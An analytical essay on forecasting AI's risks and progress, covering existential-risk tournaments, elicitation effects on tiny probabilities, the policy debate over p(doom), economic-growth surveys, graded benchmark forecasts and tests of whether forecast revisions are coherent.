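Questions about the harm transformative AI might do often call for much smaller probabilities than questions about when it will arrive. A forecaster may have to choose between 1% and one in a million, with no similar past event as a guide.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Bridget Williams, who wrote up part of the results with the institute, counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts among the 169 participants. They revised their forecasts in teams over four stages, wrote down their reasons and could win prizes for good arguments. A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant a population below 5,000. Hadshar reports these medians for AI as the cause:

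| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The AI experts' median probability of extinction was 200 times the superforecasters' by 2030, but only 8 times by 2100. Forecasters within each group also disagreed widely. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out that the middle half of the AI experts' forecasts for extinction by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The superforecasters' upper quartile was 1%, and their lower quartile was too close to zero to read off the published chart.

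At least half the superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2030 at one in a million or less. The median doesn't show how many answered exactly 0%. The difference between zero and one in a million matters for decisions, because a one-in-a-million chance of everyone alive dying amounts to about 8,000 expected deaths.

The experts and superforecasters differed in more than expertise. According to a discussion of the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement very concerned with extinction, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half the experts and a fifth of the superforecasters dropped out. People who gave high probabilities for AI risk also tended to do so for pandemics and nuclear war, so their AI forecasts may partly reflect a general view of how fragile the world is.

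Few participants changed their minds. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest that people looked for evidence confirming their views when they were unlikely to be embarrassed by being proved wrong. The participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and they overestimated how worried others were.

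The Forecasting Research Institute then brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI risk. It reports that the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, the institute's research director says the groups looked for questions resolving by 2030 that might settle the matter, but the best one would have closed only about 1 percentage point of a gap of roughly 25. Much of their disagreement was about timing, since the worried group gave a 40% chance to a broader set of disasters over the next thousand years and the sceptics gave 30%.

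The gap between experts' and superforecasters' forecasts can change a decision. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses the tournament's figures to assess whether faster science is worth the danger from new technology. The experts' forecasts imply a yearly extinction risk 143 times the superforecasters', which could reverse the answer for anyone who expects humanity would otherwise have a long future. The two groups' forecasts of yearly deaths differ by a factor of 18, but both are too low to affect the answer much.

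The tournament's forecasts also predate ChatGPT, since participants stopped updating them in October 2022, a month before its release. In a later questionnaire, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% when they assumed that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2070. The 1% figure is the better starting point for anyone who now thinks it almost certain that artificial general intelligence will arrive by then.

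### Percentages and "1 in X"

The institute also surveyed members of the public, mostly college graduates from the UK and the US. When respondents were asked for a percentage, the median chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5%. When respondents were asked for odds of "1 in X" and given examples of rare events such as death by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million, lower by a factor of 750,000.

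Rounding to whole percentages explains part of the difference. But 1% is still 150,000 times 1 in 15 million, and rounding doesn't explain why the median was 5% rather than 1%.

The examples may have had a larger effect. The lifetime chance of dying from lightning is about 1 in 300,000, so a person who feels that extinction is much less likely than that will give odds of one in millions. One reader of the announcement expected the unit to matter even without examples, because people see long odds in lotteries and percentages in elections. To that reader, 0.1% sounds low and "1 in 1,000" sounds high, although they are equal.

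The experiment changed the unit and the examples together, so it can't separate their effects. Another reader proposed reversing the pairing, with rare events in percentages (0.0003% for death by lightning) and common ones as odds (1 in 6 for a die landing on five). If people follow the examples, the percentage version should produce the lower answers.

Both explanations require that respondents had no firm number in mind, since anyone who believed 5% could have written "1 in 20". Many probably believed only that extinction was possible but very unlikely, and let the answer format guide how small a number they gave. The lower median isn't more trustworthy just because it is lower. For causes that don't involve people, the tournament's superforecasters gave a 0.0043% chance of extinction by 2100, and that risk alone is about 650 times as high as 1 in 15 million.

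An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, was surprised by the size of the effect but thought it was smaller for the tournament's participants, because most experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. A critic replied that a smaller effect could still be enormous. If asking for odds lowered superforecasters' answers by a factor of only 1,000, their 0.38% forecast for extinction from AI by 2100 would become about 1 in 260,000.

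The tournament partly supports the employee's view. Superforecasters used percentages and still answered 0.0001% for 2030, so the format didn't confine them to whole numbers. The evidence is weaker for AI experts. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, which *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) uses for comparison, 1,321 AI researchers gave a median of 5% for extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, the same round number the public chose for extinction from any cause.

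No published study seems to have tested both formats on experts yet. Zhu and colleagues compared other formats by asking online volunteers about ordinary quantities. Karger says that nobody knows how to elicit very low probabilities and that the tournament's figures could be too high or too low.

### Catastrophe forecasts in 2026

The institute asked LEAP, its expert panel, similar questions in May and June 2026. In September it launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), which collects forecasts from language models. Both use the tournament's threshold of 10% of humanity. The figures come from the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* and *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

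| AI-caused catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP, median expert | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| LEAP, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP, if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| AIRO, median of four models | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

LEAP's figures for 2050 and 2100 are less than half those the AI experts gave in the 2022 tournament, although AI has advanced quickly since. LEAP includes many economists and policy specialists, while the tournament drew heavily on effective altruists, so the lower figures don't show that experts have become less worried.

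Every week, each model in the institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) searches the web, reads sources and submits probabilities with a short explanation. At launch the four models were GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. Their forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra).

The published median of 6% doesn't reflect how extreme the highest and lowest of the four forecasts are, because it is the average of the middle two. The mean of all four is about 5.3%. Neither of the middle two can be below 4.5%, so Opus 5's forecast is well below the other three. The median would still be 6% if Opus 5 had answered 0%. It would also be 6% if GPT-6 Astra had answered 50%, although the mean would rise to 16%.

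The same is true of medians across people. In 2023, the AI researchers' median was 5% but their mean was 16.2%, because a minority gave very high probabilities.

The agreement among the other three models is weak evidence that they are right. Two of the four models come from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, they were trained on much the same text, and they may find the same published forecasts when they search. The institute notes that an AI model matched superforecasters on its forecasting benchmark in July 2026, but success on questions that resolve soon is weak evidence for the accuracy of a 6% forecast of mass death by 2050.

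Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) thought simulated experts were promising because their risk estimates correlate highly with those of human experts. A high correlation shows that models rank risks as people do, but their probabilities could still be too high or too low. AIRO's figure for 2050 is three times LEAP's.

The severity threshold has a larger effect than the choice between people and models. Ten percent of humanity is more than 800 million people, so a disaster that killed 400 million wouldn't count as a catastrophe. The median LEAP expert gave a 62% chance that, by 2050, AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. That is 31 times the figure for a catastrophe.

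A looser definition of catastrophe can make a near-term forecast look far more alarming. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* describes a study in which 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least 10% likely to have catastrophic outcomes within five years. But "catastrophic" included more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or a global collapse of democracy (University of Queensland, 2026). MIT FutureTech also told experts to rate a risk that could cause several kinds of harm at the highest severity level that applied.

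The answer form may also have raised these figures. The experts divided their probability among five levels of severity, so an even spread would put 20% on each level. If people move their answers 30% of the way towards an even spread, as in the earlier illustration of how bins affect answers, someone who thinks a catastrophe is impossible will still give it 6%.

Forecasters must also decide what counts as caused by AI. LEAP asked about catastrophes "directly caused" by AI, and AIRO asks about those in which AI is the proximate cause. If a terrorist uses a chatbot to design a virus, two forecasters who agree about the danger may answer differently. Some LEAP members thought AI was so entangled with other threats that they could hardly imagine a catastrophe without it, while others treated nuclear war and pandemics as largely separate. A peaceful but permanent loss of human control would count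 under the AI researchers' question but not under LEAP's, because it might not kill anyone.

### Whether the probabilities should inform policy

In September 2026, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* reported that insiders still express their fears as "p(doom)", a best guess at the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI, although there is no scientific method for setting it. Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should ignore such numbers. They don't object to the forecasts as research, but they argue that a probability is only as good as the reasoning behind it, and that a state that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification they could accept.

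They consider three ways to justify a probability. An insurer can count accidents among similar drivers, but no past event resembles extinction by AI. Animal extinctions and the industrial revolution are not evidence of whether people will lose control of a superintelligent system. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids by extrapolating from thousands of small impacts and using physics to calculate the damage, but there is no comparable theory of AI. That leaves personal judgement, which differed by a factor of at least 100 in the tournament.

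Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record can't justify those judgements. They imagine two forecasters who answer questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. One always gives the true probability, and the other does the same but never goes below 1%. They calculate that the first would need about a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of getting a better logarithmic score than the second, and about a trillion for a better Brier score.

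These figures are so large because the two forecasters answer different questions, and only one question in a hundred concerns an event rarer than 1%. If both answered the same questions, all about events that rare, a little over a thousand questions would be enough under the logarithmic score. Overestimates of rare events are therefore detectable in principle, but the practical objection stands because nobody has a thousand resolved questions that resemble human extinction.

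Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who expect AI to change the world are more likely to study it and people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They add that the logarithmic score penalizes underestimates of rare events so heavily that an unsure forecaster will report the high end of his range. This last argument is weaker, because a proper score rewards a forecaster for reporting his overall probability. If he finds 1% and 0.01% equally plausible, his overall probability is their average, about 0.5%.

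Narayanan and Kapoor set aside reasons why the estimates might be too low because they think whoever wants to restrict a technology carries the burden of proof. That argument leaves the size of the risk open. One reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their claims that restricting AI is unnecessary or would increase the danger. They want policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked for policies that also help if it is high.

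Like Katja Grace, Karger argues that officials already rely on unstated guesses about these dangers. He adds that writing the numbers down lets people see where they disagree, and compares this to the surveys that have tracked economists' expectations of inflation for decades. He grants that officials find it hard to rely on an unexplained number from a crowd. The comparison with inflation is imperfect, because each inflation forecast can be checked against a published figure within a few years.

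Another reader objected that p(doom) mixes the danger of the technology with guesses about how people will respond, so an official can't use it to judge how much a policy would change the risk. Better forecasting wouldn't solve this problem. If everyone were sure that a mission would deflect an asteroid, the chance of disaster would be close to zero, but cancelling the mission would still be a mistake. Forecasts made with and without a policy would be more useful. The MIT study took a step in this direction by asking about pragmatic mitigations, which lowered the number of risks given at least a 10% chance of catastrophe from 18 to 5.

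Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody should base a law on the difference between 2% and 6%, but some decisions need much less precision. The four median probabilities of a catastrophe by 2050 (one from each of the tournament's two groups, one from LEAP and one from AIRO) all lie between 0.7% and 6%, so a precaution worth taking at 0.1% would be justified under any of them. This argument fails if asking for answers as "1 in X" changes experts' estimates as much as it changed the public's, so the missing experiment would be more valuable than another survey in percentages.

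### Forecasts of economic growth

Catastrophe questions ask how likely an event of a given size is, whereas economic forecasts usually ask for the size of an outcome at a given probability. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Participants gave the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles of average yearly US growth over the five years to 2030 and the five years to 2050. They gave one set of forecasts for the future they expected and another assuming rapid AI progress by 2030, defined much as in LEAP's rapid scenario.

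The median economist expected 2.5% growth in both periods. With rapid progress, this rose to 3.3% in the first period and 3.5% in the second. The 10% and 90% quantiles for that second-period forecast were 1% and 7%. The AI experts' median for the second period with rapid progress was 5.3%.

The researchers took the median of each quantile for their main results. To show disagreement, they also fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. These pooled distributions give the following probabilities for average growth in 2045–2049.

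| Group | Assumption | Below 0% | Above 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | None | 7.2% | 0.9% |
| | Rapid AI progress | 4.4% | 5.0% |
| AI experts | None | 3.8% | 1.4% |
| | Rapid AI progress | 2.1% | 10.4% |
| Superforecasters | None | 5.8% | 0.4% |
| | Rapid AI progress | 4.4% | 5.6% |

The form allowed forecasts of explosive growth. One economist entered 20% a year for what they called "material utopia for all". In *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026), a superforecaster who took part reports a median of 32% a year from 2030 to 2050 on an equivalent LEAP question, with 10% and 90% quantiles of 11% and 85%. Growth of 32% a year for twenty years would make the economy about 260 times as large.

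Three quantiles can still fail to reveal a small chance of such growth. Suppose an economist gives a 93% chance to ordinary growth, centred on 2.5% with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and a 7% chance to growth of 30%. The economist's honest 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles are 0.6%, 2.6% and 5.3%. These resemble the answers of the median economist, whose 90% quantile was about 5%. A bell curve fitted to them gives growth above 10% a chance of about 1 in 20,000, and puts average growth at 3.0% instead of the correct 4.4%.

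Asking about rapid progress separately recovers much of this tail. Economists gave rapid progress a 14% chance on average. If 30% growth can happen only with rapid progress, a 7% overall chance of such growth becomes a 50% chance given rapid progress, which the three quantiles show. An outcome that can happen only in the rapid scenario needs an overall chance of only 1.4%, rather than 10%, to reach that scenario's 90% quantile. Even for that scenario, the median economist's 90% quantile was only 7% growth, so economists' low forecasts mostly reflect their beliefs rather than the limits of the form.

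The superforecaster thinks many of the forecasts are too cautious by a factor of about ten, and suspects that participants relied too much on past growth and didn't consider companies staffed mostly by AI. The sample may also have leaned towards caution. Of the 2,209 people on the initial list of AI industry professionals, 30 took part, and those who expect the largest effects may have been too busy to spend a day on a survey.

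Karger and colleagues capped growth at 10% to keep a few answers from dominating the pooled variance, which removed part of the tail that participants did express. The cap treats 30% growth as 10%, although five years at 30% make an economy 3.7 times as large and five years at 10% make it 1.6 times as large. For the imagined economist above, the cap would lower average growth from 4.4% to 3.0% even if the fitted curve were perfect. The analysis also sets a similar floor on the share of adults in the labour force. With rapid progress, the economists' pooled forecast gives a more than 14% chance that this share falls below 45% by 2050, but does not show how far below.

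Collapse is harder to detect in these forecasts than explosive growth. The published charts put a mild five-year recession and the destruction of most industry in the same category, "below 0%". A collapse from war or a pandemic also needn't depend on rapid AI progress, so the separate scenario of rapid AI progress reveals less about it. If the overall chance of collapse is below 10%, it may not affect the 10% quantile.

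The five-year windows also miss earlier collapses and booms. An economy that lost half its output in 2035 and was recovering at 8% a year in the late 2040s would count as a success. Conversely, one economist wrote that if the boom came in 2040–2045 and AI had then spread everywhere, growth in 2045–2050 would be much lower. A question about the size of the economy in 2050 would capture both cases. Participants could give the probability that output will be below half its 2025 level, above 5 times that level and above 100 times that level.

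## What resolved and revised AI forecasts show

Of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament on catastrophic risks, 38 have now resolved. Four of them concerned AI's performance on tests, and AI did better than participants expected on all four. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group assigned to the results.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
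|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

The institute calls these the probabilities of "the achieved outcomes", which could mean the probability of only the range the score fell in, or of that range and everything above it. If a form had ten equally likely ranges, a perfect forecaster would give 10% to each, so 9.3% for a single range would be unremarkable. If 9.3% covers every score at least that high, the result was well into the superforecasters' upper tail. Similarly, 2.3% for a gold medal in 2025 alone is a smaller mistake than 2.3% for one by the end of 2025. The scores were higher than forecasters anticipated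 on either reading, but the size of the error depends on which reading is right.

Jacob Steinhardt's forecasting contests give clearer evidence about the tail. In *AI forecasting two years in*, he explains that forecasters gave complete probability distributions for the best score any system would reach on MATH and MMLU by a fixed date. According to Sarma and colleagues, the true scores fell in the far right tail of those distributions. Professional superforecasters were furthest off, while the Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt were the best calibrated. Machine learning researchers had improved by the second year, but the superforecasters still predicted scores that were too low.

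Experts also underestimated progress outside benchmarks. *The AI Risk Spectrum* reports that in mid-2022, a few months before ChatGPT's release, researchers told AI Impacts that AI was years away from being able to write a high school history essay.

### Forecasts from 2024 and 2025

Todd joined LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, in August 2025. His October 2026 review compares the panel's forecasts and his own with what happened. One of the measures is the 80% time horizon from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. This is the length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person.

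| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd, higher than most) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd, higher than most) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
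| Share of work tasks assisted by AI | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd gives two reasons for his misses. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether this would last, so he often forecast a value halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread how benchmark scores rise. On a steady trend, a rise from 2% to 4% takes about as long as one from 10% to 20%, because each roughly doubles the odds of solving a problem. Someone who sees the first rise and expects another two percentage points will forecast far too low a score.

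The largest miss was in mathematics. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, in about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, and in November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the company's AI had helped find. Both are Millennium Prize Problems. Todd had given a 7% chance of such a result by December 2027.

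Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that in the summer of 2026, a few months before AI solved a Millennium problem, leading human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance of it happening that year. He writes that the best AI forecasting systems now equal or beat top humans on ordinary questions, but that AI has progressed faster than forecast every year. Some experts he spoke to don't think this repeated underestimate needs a special explanation.

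### Carlini's quiz

The machine learning researcher Nicholas Carlini published a quiz in late 2024 with 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030, many of which called for 90% intervals. He analysed the answers the following February, when it was too early to grade them (Carlini, 2025). He thought he might begin to resolve some questions in 2026.

Regardless of the grades, at least half of the 90% intervals that readers gave for one question will miss the outcome. Readers were estimating the percentage of contestants that the best AI system would beat in a programming competition. They could have answered 0 to 100, but their intervals were so narrow and scattered that no possible outcome falls inside more than half of them.

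Calibrated forecasters can occasionally be this divided, since they may have seen different evidence. But if only 10% of their intervals miss overall, half the forecasters can miss on at most one question in five. Carlini found overconfidence across all the questions, including a few 90% intervals of exactly $300 billion to $500 billion for the value of the leading AI companies. Few people included zero in their range for a question about self-driving cars, although he thought there was probably more than a 5% chance that governments would ban them. If so, a lower limit set at the 5th percentile would have to be zero.

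Carlini's respondents were readers of his website, and he asked them for ranges, the format that produces the narrowest intervals in laboratory studies. He also capped answers to one question at $3 trillion, and many people expected the 2030 figure to reach or exceed that.

### Forecasts that were too early

Participants in the 2022 tournament overestimated progress in green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines captured 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters' median forecast was 320,000 and experts' was 600,000. The Forecasting Research Institute also found that, over all 38 questions, individual forecasters did no better than simply assuming no change or extending the current trend.

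Leaders of AI companies have mostly predicted advances somewhat too early. Todd finds that people would have done well to read "in six months" as "in six to 18 months". AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) reports a worse record. By September 2026 it had graded five prominent predictions and marked four as missed, including Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The fifth predicted a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad. But the site picks the most prominent claims, and predictions about near dates can be graded first, while a prediction that AI will achieve little by 2040 is still open.

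Progress has also been slower than in the scenario *AI 2027*. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that it was about 65% of the predicted pace on quantitative measures. They raised this to about 75% after more data came in, and by August 2026 the group's estimate was 70% to 90%. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score was only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue, however, was about $20 billion by the end of 2025, above the predicted $18 billion.

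A pace below 1 doesn't necessarily mean the forecast was wrong, because *AI 2027* described the most likely course of events, which is faster than the median one when the distribution of timelines has a long late tail.

Most forecasters were right that AI wouldn't yet have large effects on GDP or employment. Todd predicted this too, but underestimated what AI could do. The record so far therefore gives more reason to bring forward forecasts of AI's abilities than forecasts of its economic effects.

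Political forecasts have done worse than technical ones. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast *What 2026 Looks Like*. Kokotajlo correctly predicted chatbots, then models that write notes to themselves, then agents, and he was about right on the computing power of the largest training run in 2024. He wrongly predicted a surge of AI propaganda and an internet split into ideological blocs. *AI 2027* also had China centralising its AI laboratories by mid-2026, which it has not done. Adding the chance of a deliberate slowdown to the AI Futures Project's forecasts therefore requires a political forecast, which is the less reliable kind.

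### A million forecasts

The broadest evidence in forecasters' favour is a study by Michael Gilead and colleagues at Tel Aviv University, published in PNAS in October 2026. An earlier version is titled *The knowability of the future*. *Study from Tel Aviv University*, a report in Hebrew (Blizovsky, 2026), gives the sample as 1,014,122 forecasts over ten years from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus. According to the abstract, reproduced in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (Tabarrok, 2026), events given a probability of *p*% happened about *p*% of the time.

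The average hides errors in particular subjects. Blizovsky reports that the crowds gave probabilities that were too high for technology and military conflict and too low for elections. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026), a study of Kalshi and Polymarket, also warns that pooling subjects can hide large differences. If events priced at 10% happen 5% of the time in one subject and 15% of the time in another with the same number of events, the pooled rate is 10%, which matches the price exactly.

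The error for technology is the opposite of the one in forecasts of AI benchmarks, but the two findings are compatible. Technology covers much more than AI, and a contract on whether something will happen by a deadline is a different test from a forecast of a score. Gilead and colleagues also studied the probabilities of events, not whether people's intervals for a quantity are wide enough. Their results are a good reason to trust a crowd's 30% on an ordinary question, but a much weaker reason to trust its 1% on a question about AI in 2050.

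### Late medians or narrow intervals

If the four test results in the tournament were independent, the superforecasters' probability that all of them would happen is the product of the four figures:

0.023 × 0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 = 0.00003, or 0.003%.

But the results probably share a cause, since better language models raise all four scores. In the extreme case, AI wins a gold medal only if it also reaches the other three scores, and the joint probability is the smallest of the four, 2.3%. These figures differ by a factor of more than 700, and the published results don't show which is closer.

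For the domain experts, the same calculation gives 0.2% assuming independence and 8.6% assuming a single cause. The results therefore favour the experts' forecasts over the superforecasters' by 65 to 1 in the first case but only about 4 to 1 in the second. Across all resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and participants' accuracy was almost uncorrelated with their views on long-term risks.

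The direction of the misses suggests that the medians were too late. If the intervals were only too narrow, outcomes should fall outside them on both sides, but all five outcomes in the table of LEAP-era forecasts came faster than the median forecast. With unbiased medians, this would happen one time in 32 if the five outcomes were unrelated, but about half the time if they all followed the general pace of AI.

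The timing of the review also exaggerates the pattern, because a forecast for the end of 2026 can prove too slow by April but can't be shown to be too fast until December. Todd's own median forecast of $225 billion for the leading AI companies' annualized revenue at the end of 2026 was still unresolved when he wrote, and may prove too high.

The error in the 2054 forecast is harder to explain by the width of the distribution alone. The median was about 30 years away, and the proof came after two. If a researcher's forecast was lognormal with that median and the invented forecaster's log standard deviation of 1.2, the chance of a proof within two years was 1.2%. Raising that chance to even 5% would take a log standard deviation of ln(30/2)/1.645, or 1.65, which makes the 90% interval 2 to 450 years. Few people would state an interval that wide, so a forecaster with that median was unlikely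 to give the real date a sizeable probability.

Todd's intervals, however, may have been about right. Three of the five outcomes fell inside them. If he gave the 25% and 75% quantiles that LEAP requests, a calibrated forecaster would expect two or three hits. If they were 90% intervals, a calibrated forecaster would miss two or more only 8% of the time. Both of his misses forecast much slower progress than occurred, but two misses would fall on the same side half the time by chance.

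In 2022 a forecaster couldn't have known that AI would beat expectations and hydrogen would fall short. Moving every technology's median earlier would have improved the AI forecasts and made the others worse, while wider intervals would have helped with both. A forecaster needs a reason specific to AI to move the median, and Todd's two explanations each provide one. They also support wider intervals. A median halfway between two possible trends is sensible, but the interval should then include both.

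### How a model's assumptions set the early tail

The AI Futures Project forecasts when AI will become an Automated Coder, able to replace a leading company's software engineers. Its simplest model, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. The model assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at a constant rate. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. Uplift minus 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or about 4.25, doublings. At 5 months each, these take about 21 months, which puts the model's forecast at May 2028.

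Changing one input shifts this date considerably. A doubling time of 3.5 months, which the group derives from surveys of Anthropic's staff, gives November 2027. A present uplift of 1.04, roughly the lowest value Kokotajlo considers plausible, gives spring 2030.

The group's older method extrapolates METR's time horizon. Here the early tail depends on whether growth is faster than exponential, meaning that each doubling takes less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes *d* months and each later one is shorter by a fraction *r*, then *n* doublings take

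*d* × (1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*)/*r*

months. The table applies this to an 80% time horizon that starts at 3 hours and first doubles in 4 months, which is Kokotajlo's estimate. It counts a year of work as 2,000 hours.

| Each doubling takes | Months to a horizon of 1 work year | Months to a horizon of 3 work years |
|---|---|---|
| The same time as the last | 37.5 | 43.9 |
| 10% less time | 25.1 | 27.4 |
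| 20% less time | 17.5 | 18.3 |

If a forecaster gives these rows probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, the chance of reaching either horizon within 20 months is 10%, the probability of the last row. Better data on current time horizons would hardly change that chance, because the three rows differ little over the first few doublings. The second doubling takes 4 months in the first row and 3.2 in the last. The early tail therefore depends mostly on the forecaster's judgement about the shape of the curve. The required horizon matters a good deal with steady growth but hardly matters with faster-than-exponential growth.

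The group says that people disagree strongly about this shape, which can lead to vastly different predictions. It is also unsure which time horizon, if any, corresponds to an Automated Coder. In August it added the methods based on uplift and revenue for these reasons, and found that all three methods gave similar dates. Forecasts with similar medians can still have very different tails, as the three forecasters' overall views that month show.

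| Automated Coder, August 2026 | 10% quantile | Median | 90% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Their 10% quantiles are within five months of one another, and their 90% quantiles are forty years apart.

The group's November update relied on METR, which estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues derived their 1.7-fold speed-up from these figures, then kept only the simulated futures that matched that speed-up. In those futures, the median arrival date for a Superhuman AI Researcher, an AI that could replace all of a company's human researchers, was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations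 gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

This filtering is a standard way to update a model, but it makes the new forecast depend on the old one's tail. Even Kokotajlo's distribution had given such a speed-up less than a 4% chance, so the filter keeps only a small, extreme fraction of the simulations, which nobody had been able to check. When the group also required the simulations to match its estimated speed-up of 1.2 for May, the forecast moved later.

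The filter also treats the AI speed-up of 1.7 as known, although METR wouldn't have been surprised by an overall acceleration anywhere from 1.3 to 3. Raising each figure to the power 0.8, which turns 2 into 1.7, gives an AI speed-up between 1.2 and 2.4. Weighting the simulations by how well they fit that whole range would keep more of the slower ones. The group tried to find out why its model had been wrong but reached no firm conclusion, and its final forecasts also drew on the other methods.

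### When a revision is too large

We can test forecasters before an event happens by looking at how their probabilities change. A coherent forecaster's probability today must equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later. If they expected to change their mind in a particular direction, they would already have a reason to do so.

Suppose such a forecaster gives an event a 5% chance, and let *q* be the chance that this forecast later reaches 50% or more. In the cases where it does, the event happens at least half the time, so the event's overall probability is at least *q*/2. Since that probability is 5%, *q* is at most 10%. In general, the chance that a forecast ever rises from *p* to a higher probability *h* is at most *p*/*h*.

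The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts three times in 2026. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The main reasons were new data on time horizons and a shorter estimated doubling time, which Kokotajlo cut from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered his estimate of the horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. If the horizon starts at 3 hours and doubles at a steady rate, the shorter doubling time brings the forecast forward by 16 months and the lower requirement brings it forward by another 6. The August revision was small. In November all the authors came to expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown.

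The last revision was large, but it doesn't fail the coherence test. In August, Lifland gave a 10% chance of an Automated Coder by June 2027 and 50% by January 2030. A lognormal curve through those points gives 20% by the end of 2027. A Superhuman AI Researcher is harder to build, so suppose Lifland gave it a 10% chance by the same date. A coherent forecaster would move from 10% to above 50% up to one time in five.

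The speed-up itself is a harder case, because the group gave it a probability of less than 4% and within three months treated it as the best estimate. If "best estimate" means a probability of at least 50%, a coherent forecaster should make such a change less than 8% of the time.

Metaculus's median dates need more careful interpretation, because the test applies to the probability of a fixed event, not to a median date. A forecaster who always gives general AI a 6.7% chance of arriving in the coming year has a median ten years away. Each year without an arrival moves that median a year later, even though the forecaster has made no mistake. Between December 2024 and mid-2026, the Metaculus community's median for general AI moved earlier, then later, then earlier again.

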